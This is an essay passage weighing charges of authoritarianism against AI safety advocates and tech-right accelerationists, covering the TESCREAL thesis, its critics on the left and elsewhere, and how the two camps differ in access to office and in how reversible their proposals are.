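Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the suspicion that companies invented the danger of AI to win favourable rules. Alexander notes that Dario Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before he worked in technology. The article also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

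This evidence is convincing about the origin of the warnings but less so about Anthropic's current lobbying, since a company can sincerely fear its product and still prefer the rules that hurt its competitors most.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres think the two camps share an ideology as well as a history. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, extropians, singularitarians and cosmists have overlapping hopes of redesigning human beings, creating superhuman minds and settling space. The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Longtermists believe that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

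*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument. Twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, developed transhumanism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or close to it and share many of its members and funders. Gebru and Torres say these movements also inherited its preoccupation with IQ and expect either paradise or apocalypse from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task.

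Gebru and Torres's thesis bears on authoritarianism mainly through their argument that companies describe building AGI as a safety project while "centralizing power, and evading accountability". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that racism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The wealthy people whom Gebru and Torres connect to these ideas include Thiel, Musk and Andreessen, but also Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin.

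In the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres calls the quarrel between accelerationists and longtermists a "family dispute". Torres would place the two about an inch apart on an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, and both about three feet from the researchers who study AI's present harms. Verdon wants civilisation to use as much energy as possible, while longtermists want as much value as possible, usually meaning happy lives. Both goals lead to an enormous civilisation spread across space, perhaps made up mostly of digital minds. Torres acknowledges the camps disagree about whether AI could kill everyone and whether governments should regulate it.

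That disagreement is a large exception when the question is who should have power over AI. Brennan argues that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of the people in it. To a medieval peasant, Republicans and Democrats would seem to agree about nearly everything important, such as voting and equality before the law, but they are separate parties. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assume that AI will transform the world, but Andreessen thinks delaying it kills people, while Yudkowsky thinks rushing it will. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that the tactics Torres presents as sinister are mostly fundraising, networking and media advice.

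Gebru and Torres's thesis has critics on the left too. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, whom Bungacast interviewed in *Are we living in fast times* (2025), wrote an essay that treats it as a conspiracy theory. They argue that each of these philosophies has had a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres ignore. The conspiracy theory label seems unfair, because the shared funders and conferences are real and ideas can spread through them without a plot. The point about progressives is stronger, because it shows that a person can hold these ideas without being authoritarian.

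Origins are also poor evidence of what people believe now. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, but that doesn't discredit correlation. Even a convincing link to eugenics would not establish a link to unaccountable rule, since elected legislatures in the United States and Sweden passed compulsory sterilisation laws that were gravely unjust.

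The thesis therefore only weakly supports a charge of authoritarianism against anyone. If it is right, though, it counts against safety advocates as well as accelerationists. A safety advocate who quotes Gebru and Torres against Andreessen has to explain why their argument about intellectual roots, funders and visions of utopia doesn't apply to Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The advocate would be more consistent using an argument that doesn't depend on intellectual roots, such as Slobodian and Tarnoff's account of how states come to rely on Musk's systems.

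### Left critics against both sides

Several left critics made the double charge explicitly in 2026. In Truthout that September, the writer Tim Scott compared the two letters that AI companies and their employees had published in July. He argued that "Open Weights" would put AI into every institution and that "Pacing the Frontier" would make the leading laboratories indispensable to the officials regulating them. Together, in his view, the letters would spread AI everywhere while ownership stayed at the top. Scott accepts that many signatories may be sincere and that a slowdown may be necessary, but he asks who would decide when to slow down, what would trigger the decision, and how to stop the largest companies from writing the rules.

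These are good questions, and "Pacing the Frontier" does not answer them. Scott is less persuasive when he says that both letters treat AI's advance as inevitable, since one of them asks for ways to slow it. He also does not find the camps equally authoritarian in doctrine. He places neoreaction at the "authoritarian edge" of techno-optimism, while he faults the safety side for giving too much authority to experts and companies.

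In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) refuses to choose between predictions of doom and promises of salvation. Lennard finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk warned of catastrophe just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. But if the warnings were meant to distract voters, they failed, since two months later voters rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure on them.

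Other critics put both camps under one label. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, divides "technofascism" into two main parts, the Dark Enlightenment and an "AI cult" that includes effective altruism and rationalism. It's Her Factory's *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction* calls both the Dark Enlightenment and TESCREAL forms of neoreaction. Labels this broad are nearly useless for judging doctrine, because they cover both Yarvin, who wants to abolish elections, and people who lobby elected legislators for a transparency law.

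*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a narrower criticism. It argues that the AI safety movement's idea of catastrophe has shaped the frameworks where companies set out the dangers they will guard against. Its complaint is that people harmed by AI in ordinary ways may have no say in what counts as a danger. This criticism applies to safety advocates even if none of them holds authoritarian beliefs.

### Where the two cases differ

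The clearest difference is that some in the tech right's circle explicitly reject democracy. Yarvin designed a state without elections, and rich men befriended and financed him. The safety movement has no comparable figure. Yudkowsky's pivotal act was a plan for an emergency, although Thiel expects people to give up their freedom in emergencies. This difference counts against Yarvin and Land, and to a lesser degree against those who helped them, but not against e/acc, whose founding texts contain no plan for a state without elections.

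The two sides also differ at present in their access to office. Former partners of Andreessen's firm work in the Trump administration, while the government treats the safety movement as an enemy. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on 16 September 2026 an account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Johnston reports that the White House shared a similar Pentagon post and that Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "HOAX". Safety advocates had more influence under Biden, when Paul Christiano led safety work at the government's AI Safety Institute. Their record in office is cleaner partly because they have held little power there, so it is weak evidence of how they would use more.

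The two sides compare most closely on whether voters could reverse what each side wants. A legislature can repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act by an ordinary vote, just as Congress could repeal a law preempting the states. Próspera's 50-year guarantee is much harder to undo, and so is a treaty that its members enforce with air strikes. Accelerationists also favour releasing model weights, which no vote can reverse once people have downloaded them. Safety advocates reply that extinction would be the least reversible outcome. That could justify a treaty voters cannot easily leave, but only if the danger is as great as the advocates say. The same emergency would also be the enforcers' best excuse for keeping their powers.
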